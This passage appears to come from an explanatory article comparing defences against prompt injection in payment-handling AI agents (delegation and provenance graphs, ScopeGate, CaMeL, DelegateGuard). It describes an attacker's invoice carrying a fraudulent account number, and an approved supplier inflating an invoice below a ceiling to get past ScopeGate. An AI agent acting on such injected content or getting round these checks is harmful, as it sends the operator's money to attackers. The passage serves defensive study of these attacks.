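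The first five defences mainly check who holds authority and how they got it. Surapani and colleagues call this the delegation graph. Their provenance graph records where information came from and where it may go. The attacker appears only in the provenance graph, as the source of the account number. Surapani and colleagues argue that whenever an agent uses a tool, a service should check the delegation graph for what authority is available and the provenance graph for whether the content behind the action is entitled to use it.

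ScopeGate refuses the payment because the operator never approved that account, and it would refuse to pay a genuine new supplier for the same reason. It does not track where the account number came from. An outsider can still choose among the values that the operator has approved. If the operator's ceiling were $5,000, for example, an approved supplier could send an invoice for $4,900 instead of $900, and ScopeGate would allow the payment.

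CaMeL could refuse every account number from an email, but then the agent could not pay new suppliers without help either. In both systems, a person has to decide whether a new account belongs to the supplier. A confirmation box that shows the details from the invoice would be little help, since the attacker wrote them. The person needs to compare the account number with a separate source, such as a signed contract, or call the supplier on a phone number they already have.

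A list of approved values works for account numbers because a business has a limited number of suppliers, but nobody can list in advance every acceptable code-review comment or email reply. For these, *DelegateGuard* recommends combining limits on authority with a check of the content and an explicit decision about which confidential data the agent may release. The content check in the paper's tests blocked far too many legitimate actions to be usable.
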